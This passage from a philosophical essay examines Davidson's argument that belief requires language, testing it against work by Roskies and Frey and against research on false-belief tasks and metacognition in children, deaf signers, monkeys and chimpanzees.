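This concession causes trouble for the second half of Davidson's argument. Arthur has never communicated with anyone. If the concept of objective truth comes only from sharing a world with others, Arthur doesn't have it, so he can't be surprised, and his fifteen minutes of stillness and his leap to the woodpile can't be what they look like. Davidson would have to say that nature had programmed Arthur to sit still when his hammering failed and to add fuel afterwards. That is possible for one episode, but harder to believe if Arthur deals with many unfamiliar problems in the same way, and Davidson himself held that a large pattern of behaviour shows thought, rather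 than any single performance. Davidson doesn't mention Arthur again in the essay.

In his 1994 lecture, Davidson explains more clearly how he thinks surprise is related to the concept of truth. His example, on page 7 of *Problems of Rationality*, is someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door, sees no dragon, and is surprised. Davidson denies that we first learn from such disappointments that beliefs can be false, because being surprised already involves recognizing the difference between what one thought and what is the case. If a creature lacked that distinction, empty closets would only change what it did next, without surprising it.

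If he is right, surprise can be evidence that a creature has the concept of truth, but the creature can't have acquired that concept by being surprised. A startled animal and a surprised one may look much alike, so an observer can't be sure she is seeing surprise in Davidson's sense unless she already has some reason to think the animal has the idea of being wrong. She had the same difficulty when she tried to show that the sun-seeking machine had a false belief.

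### From being wrong to having language

Davidson next asks what would show that a creature grasps the contrast between what it believes and what is so. He thinks that talking to someone shows it, but that telling things apart and learning do not. Suppose the man says there is a coin in his pocket and his wife says there isn't. To disagree, they must be thinking about the same pocket, and each must assume that the question has an answer that doesn't depend on who is speaking. Davidson concludes that people who understand each other have the idea of a shared world, and that this idea is enough to make belief possible.

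This shows that language is sufficient for grasping the contrast, but Davidson wants to show that it is necessary. He admits that he has no argument for this, and adds that he has no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept of objective truth. Instead of an argument, he gives the comparison with triangulation, which we have already examined, and ends by calling rationality "a social trait" that only communicators have.

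If someone has looked for an alternative for many years and admits he can't think of one, his admission carries some weight. It carries less when other people have suggested alternatives, as Ludwig did with his man on the hillside, who sees first a figure and then a tree. In 2001 Davidson wrote that his considerations were nothing like a proof and depended partly on what he thought we know "about creatures like us". That is a surprising basis for a claim about every possible thinker, since we might learn little about an octopus, and less about Arthur, from facts about how human children come to distinguish truth from error.

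### The earlier version

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. By his own account, many readers were not persuaded. "Rational Animals" was his second attempt to make the case.

The earlier thesis is about understanding speech and involves speaking only indirectly. Davidson suspects that an interpreter must also be a speaker but doesn't try to prove it. He allows that two people can understand each other without sharing a language in the ordinary sense. He also allows that we have thoughts we can't find words for, so he isn't saying that thinking is silent talking. He holds that neither thought nor language comes first or can fully explain the other.

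Davidson's argument begins from the likeness between thought and language. Wondering whether a gun is loaded requires much the same background beliefs about guns as understanding the sentence "The gun is loaded". Sentences also follow from one another as thoughts do. Someone who understands English knows that if "The gun is loaded and the door is locked" is true, "The door is locked" is true. But Davidson says this parallel creates only a presumption that thought and language depend on each other.

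Davidson then turns to how we explain what people do. A man raises his arm because he wants to attract a friend's attention and believes that this will do it. We see only the movement, and quite different pairs of beliefs and desires would explain it just as well. He might, for example, want a taxi and believe that one is coming. Watching more of his actions helps, but Davidson thinks that even a large sample could leave far too many possible explanations.

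Frank Ramsey found one way to reduce their number. He showed how to work out from a consistent pattern of choices how strongly a person wants things and how likely she thinks they are. If she would rather have a prize depend on rain than have the same prize depend on a coin landing heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Speech gives an interpreter further evidence, as in the case of "gavagai".

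Ramsey's method doesn't obviously exclude animals, since they make choices too. Roskies notes that when researchers use decision theory to study foraging, animals' choices often come close to the best available. This is less than Ramsey's method demands, because natural selection could produce animals that forage well without weighing probabilities. Still, it means Davidson can't exclude animals on the grounds that their behaviour makes no sense in terms of reasons.

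Davidson excludes them by appealing to error. He finds a use for the contrast between true and false belief in interpretation, because an interpreter has to allow for a speaker's mistakes. In Roskies's reconstruction of both essays, he holds that having beliefs requires the concept of objective truth and that this concept requires language. The coin example gave him a new argument for the first claim, but his case for the second changed little between 1975 and 1982.

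### Three meanings of "the concept of belief"

Roskies calls Davidson's central argument the "Master Argument" and reduces it to three premises. If a creature has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief. If it has the concept of belief, it has language. The conclusion that a creature with propositional attitudes has language follows as long as "the concept of belief" means the same thing throughout. Roskies accepts the first premise and tries three meanings of that phrase in the other two.

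In the richest sense, having the concept of belief includes understanding that someone else may represent the world wrongly, and when this is likely to happen. Psychologists test this with false-belief tasks, and children pass the usual versions at about age four. But two- and three-year-olds already talk. A child of that age who says "I think the ball is under the bed" has a belief about the ball, so the premise that every believer has the concept of belief is false. Some researchers think that the usual tasks are needlessly hard, and that infants show the same understanding before they can speak. If they are right, the premise that the concept requires language is false instead.

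Roskies thinks Davidson meant something much thinner than this, an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. This fits what he says about the coin, and she welcomes his use of surprise as a sign of the concept because it gives us something to look for in creatures that don't talk. But she thinks surprise doesn't require language. In one experiment she cites, five-month-old infants watched a psychologist put a toy behind a screen and then add a second. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Roskies suggests that, to be surprised, an infant need only keep an image of the two toys, compare it with what it sees, and trust its eyes over the image. She thinks similar results with monkeys count equally against the premise about language.

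Davidson can reply that an infant that trusts its eyes has replaced one state with another, and that surprise takes more than this, as the example of the coin was supposed to show. The infants might also look longer simply because an odd scene interests them. Roskies acknowledges in a note that Susan Carey's then-unpublished work had raised doubts about how to interpret some of the evidence. So the infants may not have Davidson's kind of surprise. But the more Davidson demands before he will call a reaction surprise, the less obvious it becomes that every creature with beliefs must be capable of it.

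Roskies also considers a meaning between these two, the ability to attribute representational states to oneself and others. If any representational state counts, some primates seem to have this ability, since a low-ranking animal may approach food only when a dominant male can't see it. That would again make the premise about language false. If the states have to be beliefs, used to explain what others do, Roskies finds no compelling evidence that other animals can attribute them. She allows that language might be necessary for this, so the premise about language could be true. But Davidson gives no good reason to think that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to have any, and one would expect a creature to have beliefs before it can think about them.

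On this analysis, the argument is persuasive only if a term changes meaning partway through. Believers plausibly need some grasp of how the world can differ from what they take it to be, and a full understanding of beliefs as beliefs plausibly requires language. But if these are different abilities, it doesn't follow that believers need language. Roskies claims that Davidson hasn't given us sufficient reason to deny that animals have beliefs, but she doesn't claim to have shown that they do.

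In the commentary published with Roskies's paper, Ulrike Pompe-Alama focuses on the step from having beliefs to having the concept of belief. She accepts that a person needs the concept to recognize her own belief as a belief or to attribute one to somebody else, because both involve thinking about mental states. But she sees no reason to suppose that simply taking something to be so involves such thinking. She also suggests that the premise about language would be true if having *any* concept required language, but points to theories on which infants form concepts before they speak.

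That last point wouldn't persuade Davidson, who would say that the infants in these theories are sorting things without judging them. Her first point is harder for him to answer. The man with the coin has the concept of belief, and he needs it in order to be surprised. It doesn't follow that he needed it an hour earlier, when he merely thought he had enough for the bus.

### Animals without interests

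Some philosophers drew major conclusions from arguments like Davidson's. R. G. Frey, in *Interests and Rights* (1980), used one to deny that animals have interests. Frey was a preference utilitarian, who judges an act by how far it satisfies preferences. He was answering Peter Singer, who shares that general approach and had argued that we must include animals' interests when we judge the consequences of what we do.

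Frey reasoned that a creature has interests only if it has desires, and that it can't desire anything without a corresponding belief. He argued that animals have no beliefs because they don't understand what a belief is, which requires language. If someone says that the cat believes the door is locked, Frey took her to mean that the cat holds the sentence "The door is locked" to be true. He saw no reason to think that a cat entertains sentences.

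This view is stricter than Davidson's. Davidson denies that each thought needs a sentence to express it, and he wouldn't say that believing the door is locked is a relation to some English words. A reader could therefore reject Frey's account of the cat and still be unsure about Davidson's. But both accounts depend on the claim that a creature can't have beliefs without the concept of belief. Critics of Frey attacked this claim in the same way, by saying that an animal or an infant can have beliefs about the world without having beliefs about its beliefs.

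They also objected that humans could never have developed language without already having some beliefs. Davidson thinks that thought and language develop together, so there was never a time when people had all of one and none of the other. Someone who puts language first can't give this answer, but Davidson still needs to explain the stages in between.

Tom Regan, who wrote *The Case for Animal Rights*, replied that Frey had denied animals much more than rights. On Frey's view, animals can have pleasant and painful sensations, "but that is about it". They have no preferences, wants, memories or expectations, and they can't reason, plan or intend. Regan's reply shows how much a reader has to accept along with Frey's conclusion, though it doesn't identify which premise is false. Someone who is more certain that a hungry dog wants its dinner than that belief requires the concept of belief can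 reasonably reject that requirement.

One can also accept that animals have no beliefs but reject the conclusions Frey drew from this. Frey allows that animals feel pain, and one can think it wrong to hurt a cat whether or not it has beliefs. Fellows says that denying beliefs to animals has no moral implications. Davidson wrote in a note to "Rational Animals" that he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thought or language than to those with them, "on the contrary". Roskies thinks the question matters more to morality. She points out that people have long used supposed differences between humans and animals to excuse cruelty, including the abuses of factory farming, and she holds that what we owe animals depends at least partly on what they can think and feel.

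Frey's reasoning also applies to human infants. He says they don't entertain sentences either, so by the same steps they would have no beliefs, desires or interests. Davidson likewise begins his essay by classing a week-old baby with a snail, since neither is rational, but he draws no conclusion about how anyone should treat the baby.

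## Children, deaf adults and apes in false-belief tasks

If Davidson is right that every believer understands that beliefs may be false, anyone who lacks this understanding has no beliefs. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested for this understanding with false-belief tasks, which check whether someone expects another person to act on a mistaken belief. Many people who speak or sign fail these tasks, though hardly anyone would say they have no beliefs. Some infants and apes, who have no language, seem to pass.

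The tasks don't test quite what Davidson asks for. A girl who looks for her shoes in the wrong room has a false belief, whatever she understands about belief. If she then says "I thought they were in here", she recognizes that she was wrong. Expecting her brother to look in the wrong room because he didn't see her move his shoes is a further ability, and the one psychologists usually measure. Davidson's coin example is about recognizing one's own error. He doesn't have to say that everyone who can do that can also predict other people's errors. But he thinks we get the idea of error from dealing with other people, so he should expect the two abilities to be connected.

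### Where Maxi will look

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the best-known early version of the task in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The experimenter asks children where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. According to *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, children give the right answer, the blue cupboard, from around age four.

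In a similar story, Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes out to play, and Anne moves it to a box while she is gone. *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* reports that children of three and under reliably expect Sally to look in the box, rather than just guessing. They seem to reason that she wants her marble and that the marble is in the box, without considering where she thinks it is.

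A child who answers wrongly may still have some idea of false belief. Some researchers think the question is hard mainly because the child has to hold back the first answer that comes to mind, which is where the marble really is. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined the results of 178 studies because some newer ones had found three-year-olds who passed, or conditions that helped them.

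But if a three-year-old really doesn't understand that Sally could be wrong, what the child says is still ample evidence that the child has beliefs. This is one of Roskies's reasons for rejecting Davidson's principle.

Autism makes the difficulty worse, because Davidson can't reply that the children are only a few months short of the concept of belief. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported in 1985 that most of the autistic children they tested failed a false-belief task, and the philosopher Kristin Andrews has since used autism as an objection to Davidson. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, says that most autistic children fail such tasks even when much older than the four- and five-year-olds who usually pass. A ten-year-old who fails may still correctly tell his mother that there is no milk left. His failure on the task would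 be an absurd reason to deny that he believes this.

Some autistic children and adults do pass false-belief tasks, and they are more likely to if they have mastered sentences such as "Fred thought that Mary was sleeping". Tager-Flusberg asks whether they think of beliefs as states of someone's mind or just work through the logic of the story. In one experiment she cites, other people looked towards the place where a mistaken person would search before the person searched, but autistic people who had passed the standard tasks did not. She takes this as a sign that their understanding is different or fragile. Davidson has less reason to doubt their understanding. If someone can explain that Sally will look in the basket because she was outside when the marble moved, that explanation is just the kind of evidence he asks for, however slowly the person arrived at it.

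### Ceramic cookies in Nicaragua

Children's language and their performance on false-belief tasks improve at about the same age, so it is hard to tell whether one depends on the other. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) separated language from age by studying deaf signers in Nicaragua. The country had no school for deaf children until the 1970s. When one opened, its first pupils built a simple sign language among themselves, and later pupils made it richer, so the older signers had the poorer language.

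Pyers and Senghas tested eight signers from the first group and ten from the second. They asked them to describe what happened in short videos, to see whether they used signs for mental states. The false-belief task used pictures and needed little language. In Scientific American's example, two boys store a toy under a bed, one of them leaves, and the other moves it. Participants finished the story by choosing between two pictures, one of which showed the boy coming back and looking under the bed.

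According to Tager-Flusberg, only signers who used verbs such as "think" and "know" passed, and they all belonged to the second group. Two years later, some of the older signers had learned to talk about mental states, apparently from the younger ones, and had begun to pass. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning a language drives the development of an understanding of false belief, beyond the effect of social experience.

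In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned an established language. These adults were homesigners, meaning that each used a system of gestures developed at home with hearing relatives. They were aged 26 to 35, had hardly been to school and got on well with other people. Gagne and Coppola compared them with six signers from the first group at the school and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

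Each participant was asked to choose the best of three plates, holding one, two and four cookies. Everybody picked the plate with four, then tried to eat a cookie and discovered that all four were ceramic. When the experimenter put the fake cookie back and asked again, everybody picked the plate with two. A member of the research team who had been out of sight then came in and faced the same choice, and the participant could earn 5 córdobas by predicting which plate the newcomer would pick. A second test used a matchbox that turned out to contain a key. A newcomer should match it with a candle or cigarettes, while someone who knew about the key would match it with a lock.

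| Group | Changed their own choice after finding the fakes | Predicted the newcomer's mistake about the cookies | Predicted the newcomer's mistake about the matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First group of signers | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners understood the task, since they all predicted that the newcomer would pick the plate with two cookies, the best choice for anyone who knows about the fakes, rather than the plate with one. But their mistake may have another explanation. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, and the experimenters could hear. A homesigner might have assumed that the newcomer already knew about the ceramic cookies, although the experimenter had stressed that the newcomer had not seen the game. With only four people, this is hard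 to rule out.

The evidence that language *causes* the improvement is also less clear than the 2009 study suggests. Five of the six signers from the first group did no better than they had on the same kind of test ten years earlier. Gagne and Coppola add that the improvement Pyers and Senghas saw over two years was incomplete and didn't extend to every kind of false-belief task.

The first column of results matters to Davidson as much as the other two. Gagne and Coppola say that by switching plates the participants showed they understood that their earlier belief had been false. If so, four adults could recognize their own mistakes but not foresee someone else's, and a person could fail a false-belief task while meeting Davidson's condition. But switching plates doesn't show that much, because anyone who has just bitten a ceramic cookie will choose another plate, whether or not she thinks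 about what she believed earlier. The switch is clear evidence on the middle reading of "believe falsely", since the participants corrected a false belief, but the strong reading requires more.

The homesigners also did as well as the others on a false-photograph task, in which they had to recall a scene that no longer matched what was in front of them. They could therefore distinguish how things had looked from how they looked now. But an old photograph correctly shows how things were when someone took it, so a person could understand it without having the idea of a mistake.

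The Nicaraguan research supports Davidson's claim that the concept of belief depends on language, since these adults had watched other people for decades without learning to predict their mistakes. But it challenges his claim that nobody has beliefs without that concept. The homesigners knew which cookies were real and wanted the money, and it is hard to explain their choices without saying so. Davidson might credit them with the concept on other grounds, since they communicate with their families and he didn't think that people who understand each other must share a language. The Spanish speakers are a harder case for him, because half of them failed the cookie test even though they could have said in fluent Spanish which cookies were fake.

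### Infants and apes who look in the right place

Infants can't answer questions about Maxi, so researchers measure what they look at and for how long. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who left a toy in one place and was absent when it moved to another. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* explains, the infants looked longer when she came back and searched the new place than when she searched the old one. If infants look longer at what surprises them, these infants expected her to search where she had left the toy.

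Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra used a different measure with two-year-olds in 2007. A puppet puts a ball in one of two boxes, and a woman behind a barrier reaches for it through the window above that box. Once the children know the routine, the puppet moves the ball while she isn't watching. An eye tracker then records which window the children look at before she reaches. If they look at the window above the box where she last saw the ball, they seem to anticipate her mistake.

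Christopher Krupenye and colleagues adapted this method for great apes in 2016. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a man searched for someone in an ape costume, who had changed hiding places while the man was away. The apes tended to look first at the place where the man would wrongly expect to find the person in costume. Earlier tests on apes had given negative results for decades, and one explanation of the difference is that the films interested the apes more.

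If infants and apes do have the concept of belief, then Davidson was wrong to say that it requires language. But other researchers have had great difficulty repeating the results with young children. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found, as an earlier study had, that two-year-olds were sensitive to what another person didn't know, but they found no evidence in 18-month-olds' looking times that the children expected someone with a false belief to act in any particular way. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four different tests and did not replicate the earlier results on anticipatory looking or on a task involving interaction.

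Two laboratories also repeated the experiment with the windows. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concludes that the method doesn't reliably get children to anticipate what a person will do, and so can't measure whether they understand that person's false belief. This removes an important piece of evidence that children have this understanding, though it doesn't show that they lack it. It also weakens the evidence from apes, which came from much the same method, though perhaps with better films.

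The largest test so far comes from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration among many laboratories. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a 2025 preprint by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, including Baillargeon, reports on 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The study tested the simpler distinction between a person who knows where something is and a person who doesn't, not false belief. The adults' eyes moved differently in the two cases, but the toddlers' did not, even though pilot studies had shown that toddlers could anticipate where someone was going. The researchers leave open whether the toddlers didn't understand the difference or just didn't show it in this setting.

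McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that an infant who looks longer at something may be surprised, interested or confused, or may prefer it. Testing more children won't settle which of these explains the longer look.

Other studies have had positive results. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, showed infants a person who missed a ball being moved from a box to a cup. When she returned, somebody told her, "The ball is in the cup!" The infants looked longer if she then reached for the box. They didn't do this if she heard only "The ball and the cup!", which didn't tell her where the ball was. The infants, who were barely talking, seem to have expected an informative sentence to change what she did.

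### What the infants might be doing instead

Even if all these findings held up, the infants might not be thinking about beliefs. Heyes, in *False belief in infancy*, reviewed more than 20 experiments and argued that simple novelty could explain their results. On this account, infants look longer at a scene when its colours, shapes and movements differ more from what they have just seen. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* mentions another possibility, that infants follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something". An infant who used this rule would expect the actor to go back to the old place without attributing any belief to her. The same rule would predict where Krupenye's apes looked.

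Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly suggest that infants use something between a rule and the concept of belief. On their proposal, infants keep track of what a person "registers", which is roughly where she last encountered an object. This would let them predict many mistakes about where an object is, but not mistakes about what it is. Suppose an object is red on one side and blue on the other, and someone who has seen each side separately thinks there are two objects. To predict what she will do, an infant would have to take into account how she thinks of the object as well as where she saw it. Davidson treats this dependence on how someone thinks of an object as a mark of belief when he asks whether the dog thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight.

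Grazzani and Conte (2026) tracked toddlers' eyes during a false-belief task involving an object with two identities, and found no sign that the toddlers understood the false belief. Butterfill and Apperly would predict this result, but we would also expect it if toddlers' looking didn't reflect beliefs of any kind, so it doesn't favour registration over the simpler explanations.

In a more telling experiment, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) changed the person instead of the object. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, they showed 16-month-olds the usual events, then replaced the actor with a newcomer who hadn't seen those events. The infants expected the newcomer to act on the first actor's belief, whether it was true or false. If they were thinking about beliefs, they didn't realize that different people have different ones. They might have expected anyone to go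 back to the old place, which would explain the original finding without any understanding of belief. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* argues that the question remains open, and later results have done little to settle it.

### Tom, Molly and the rain

Even someone who passes a false-belief task may not understand what it is for a belief to be false. Tom thinks it isn't raining, and he knows that Molly thinks it is. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, asks whether Tom could be aware of both beliefs without understanding that one of them is false. Davidson would say no, but Dennett would say yes, because he thinks that being aware of someone's beliefs is a practical matter of responding to those beliefs in the right ways, for example by deceiving the person who holds them.

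Butterfill thinks they are describing two different abilities, which he calls mindreading and interpreting. A mindreader knows how people come to have beliefs and what those beliefs lead them to do. An interpreter also understands why someone with a given belief *should* act as she does. Suppose Molly wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will keep her dry. A mindreader can predict that she will take one. An interpreter can also see that her belief makes it sensible to take an umbrella rather than call a taxi.

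Butterfill compares the mindreader to someone who can find her way with a map but has no idea why maps work. She can tell a good map from a bad one because the bad one gets her lost. But asked why following the good one gets her to the university, she can say only that it does, because she doesn't see that the map represents the streets. Similarly, a mindreader can sort beliefs into those that normally lead to success and those that don't. She can't use this distinction to explain why a belief leads to success, because she draws it only in terms of success.

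Butterfill concludes that a mindreader can be aware of conflicting beliefs without understanding what it is for one of them to be false. His one reservation concerns philosophers he calls pragmatists, who think a belief's truth conditions are just the conditions in which acting on it succeeds. If they are right, the mindreader understands truth as well as anybody does.

His distinction shows that a correct prediction about Maxi is weak evidence that a child understands belief. She can predict that Maxi will go to the blue cupboard if she knows that people return to where they put things. She may also know that he will come away without any chocolate. To find out whether she understands that he is *wrong*, the experimenter could ask her why he went there. If she says, "Because he thought it was still there, but it isn't", she has explained his action by a belief and contrasted that belief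 with the facts. An infant's look at the correct window is much weaker evidence of this understanding.

Butterfill doesn't quite reconcile Davidson and Dennett, however. On his account, each is right about one way of being aware of beliefs, but Davidson also made a claim about *having* them. Butterfill's mindreader surely believes that it is raining when she reads the weather correctly, yet if she doesn't understand that this belief could be false, Davidson has to say that she believes nothing. Davidson could reply that nobody manages their own beliefs well without some idea that they can be false. That reply would need an argument about the mindreader's own errors, which false-belief tasks don't provide because they test her understanding of other people's errors.

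### What Davidson could concede

Davidson's easiest reply is that he never required anyone to pass a false-belief task. He required only a modest grasp of truth and error, which is also how Roskies reads him. A three-year-old who shouts "Not there!" when her father looks for her teddy bear in the wrong place has some idea that things can differ from how someone takes them to be. An autistic child who misjudges where Sally will look may have the same idea, as may a homesigner who changes plates.

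This defends the principle against these counterexamples, but Davidson loses some support for the rest of his argument. The Nicaraguan research suggests that people need language to understand other people's false beliefs. If belief doesn't require that understanding, the research no longer supports the claim that belief requires language. Davidson also has to say what behaviour shows the modest grasp. If changing plates is enough for the homesigners, who can't tell us what they were thinking, it is hard to see why similar behaviour shouldn't be enough for an ape. If it isn't enough, we need some other reason to credit the homesigners with beliefs.

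Davidson could also say that belief comes in degrees and that young children have it only in part. This fits his remarks that there is little point in deciding where thought begins, but it doesn't describe the children very well. A three-year-old is as sure as a five-year-old that the marble is in the box, and she can say so and go and get it. By five she understands belief better, as her answers about Sally show, but there is little sign that her own belief about the marble has become more of a belief. The suggestion is even less attractive for an adult who fails the cookie test, since we would have to say that his beliefs about his work and family are only partly beliefs.

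Allowing degrees would also make it harder for Davidson to exclude apes, just as it made it harder to exclude the dog. Requiring only a modest grasp seems the better defence, because it leaves ordinary beliefs as they are. It also makes an animal's response to its own mistakes more relevant than its predictions about the mistakes of others.

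## Monkeys and chimpanzees whose expectations fail

In an experiment reported in 1928, the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He hid the cups behind a board for a while and, out of her sight, swapped the banana for lettuce. When he took the board away, she went to the correct cup, lifted it, reached for the food and stopped. She looked in and around the cup and over the floor, sometimes shrieked at the people watching, and walked off without the lettuce. When he had hidden lettuce from the start, she took it and ate it, so she wasn't simply refusing lettuce.

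On the weak reading of "believe falsely", the monkey seems to have had a false belief. Just before she lifted the cup, she was in a state that represented a banana under it, and there was no banana. She also met part of the middle reading's requirements, since she stopped acting on that state when she saw the lettuce and began to search. But her behaviour doesn't show that she knew she had been wrong, which is what Davidson means by surprise. She was right when she saw the banana go under the cup, and Tinklepaugh then swapped it for lettuce without her seeing. An animal that merely updated its picture of the world would also start looking for the banana.

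Perhaps she was only frustrated. Rats that are used to a large reward work less hard for a small one than rats that have never had anything better. This can be explained by supposing only that the rats expect something good, without any record of which food is where. Frustration would account for the monkey's shrieking and refusal, but it explains less well why she searched around the cup. An experimenter could test this by swapping the banana for another food she likes just as much. She should eat it and leave if she had expected only something good, but she might still look for the banana if that was what she had expected.

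### Declining a memory test

In a 2001 experiment, Robert Hampton, who studies animal memory, tested whether monkeys can tell beforehand that they are likely to get something wrong. Two rhesus monkeys each saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that their memory got worse as the delay grew, and that they declined tests after long delays. When they could decline, their scores stayed high even at long delays.

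The monkeys chose before the test pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been reacting to how hard the pictures were to tell apart. They might just have learned to decline after a long wait, but later experiments count against this. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline when nobody has shown them a picture to remember. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, extended the method to memory for order. Their monkeys saw five pictures in a row and had to indicate which of two had come first. When the two had appeared close together, the monkeys were less accurate and more likely to decline the test.

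Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A monkey saw six pictures, picked the one it recognized from a set of nine, and then touched one of two icons. Touching the first icon earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while touching the second earned a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

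Researchers often describe this as metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that expectations of different strengths could explain the monkeys' behavior without metacognition. A monkey that clearly remembers the picture strongly expects the better food if it takes the test. If its memory is faint, it expects the better food only weakly, and the certain reward becomes more attractive. Nothing in the monkey has to represent the memory *as* faint. The same explanation covers the bets.

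In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) also count Hampton's result as an unreflective response to evidence, meaning that the animal is sensitive to its evidence but doesn't examine it.

Carruthers gives Davidson a reason to deny that the monkeys satisfy the strong reading, but he explains their behavior by beliefs and desires of different strengths, which Davidson thinks monkeys don't have. Hampton's experiment also offers little evidence about whether monkeys satisfy the middle reading, because a monkey that declines a test has avoided a mistake instead of correcting one. Even a monkey that takes the test and touches the wrong picture may be guessing, in which case it has no false belief.

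Chimpanzees also seem to distinguish guessing from knowing. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, hid food in one of two cups, sometimes in full view. After a chimpanzee chose a cup, they offered it a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. This result also fits Carruthers's explanation, since an animal that has seen the food expects it more strongly. It would be more revealing if an animal lost a strong expectation because it learned something about where that expectation came from.

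### Sight, sound and crumbs

Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues looked for such a case in *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They worked with chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda. In the basic design, they hid food in one of two boxes and gave a chimpanzee a clue pointing to one of them. The chimpanzee chose a box, received a clue pointing to the other, and chose again.

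Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice* reports that the researchers inferred the relative strength of the clues from the animals' choices. Seeing the food was the strongest clue, followed by hearing it rattle in a shaken box, then seeing traces of it, such as crumbs. A rattle was therefore strong evidence compared with crumbs but weak evidence compared with seeing the food.

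*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract about this work, reports that in the first two experiments, with 15 chimpanzees, the animals changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong clue did. In each experiment, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Jan Engelmann, one of the study's authors, told Krywko (2025) in an interview for *The evolution of rationality* that the animals followed the evidence in about 80 percent of cases across the whole study, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

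Engelmann thinks many other animals would pass the first two tests. Passing them is also easy to explain by competing strengths of expectation. Each clue may create an expectation of a certain strength about its box, and the chimpanzee may then choose the box with the strongest expectation.

| What the experimenters did | What the chimpanzees tended to do | What the strongest pull predicts |
|---|---|---|
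| Gave a weak clue for one box, then a strong clue for the other | Switched | The same |
| Gave a strong clue for one box, then a weak clue for the other | Stayed | The same |
| Gave a rattle for one box, a view of food in a second and no clue for a third, then took the second away | Chose the box that had rattled | The same |
| Repeated a rattle they had already given | Were no more likely to choose that box | The same, unless repetition adds to the pull |
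| Showed that the first clue was misleading | Switched | No switch, unless something reduces the pull |

In the first two rows, a chimpanzee can change its choice without changing what it expects of the first box. The crumbs may attract it as much as before, while the rattle attracts it more. The third row fits this explanation slightly better than belief revision. If the chimpanzees thought there was only one piece of food and had just seen it leave with the second box, the rattle gave them no reason to prefer the first box. Their choice was sensible if they thought more than one box might hold food.

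So these results are good evidence that chimpanzees compare clues, and some evidence of correction on the middle reading. The last row is more important because the first box seems to become less attractive there.

### A stone in the box

A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out a stone, which could have made the noise, so the noise was no longer a good reason to expect food. In a control condition, the experimenter took out a leaf, which couldn't have rattled. In a visual version, the chimpanzee chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it. In the control for this version, the screen was transparent.

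*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that the 22 chimpanzees in this experiment switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen. Such a difference would again arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The effect was about as large for sound as for sight.

Philosophers call this kind of evidence *undermining*. It gives you a reason to stop believing something without giving you a reason to believe the opposite. If Amy forecasts rain and you learn that her forecasts are unreliable, her forecast no longer gives you a reason to expect rain, but you haven't learned that it will stay dry. Overriding evidence is direct evidence that a belief is false. In Melis and Monsó's example, you remember leaving your phone on the dining table, but you look at the table and see no phone.

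Conditioning alone does not easily explain a response to undermining evidence. If a chimpanzee has learned to go to boxes that rattle, it should still go to this one, which it has heard rattle. Normally that habit would weaken only after rattling boxes had turned out to be empty several times. The chimpanzee in the experiment gives up the box before finding that it has no food. It also can't simply have learned to avoid stones if it would ignore a stone that had nothing to do with its reason for choosing the box. To explain the switch, we have to say that the chimpanzee connected the stone with the noise, and the noise with its expectation of food.

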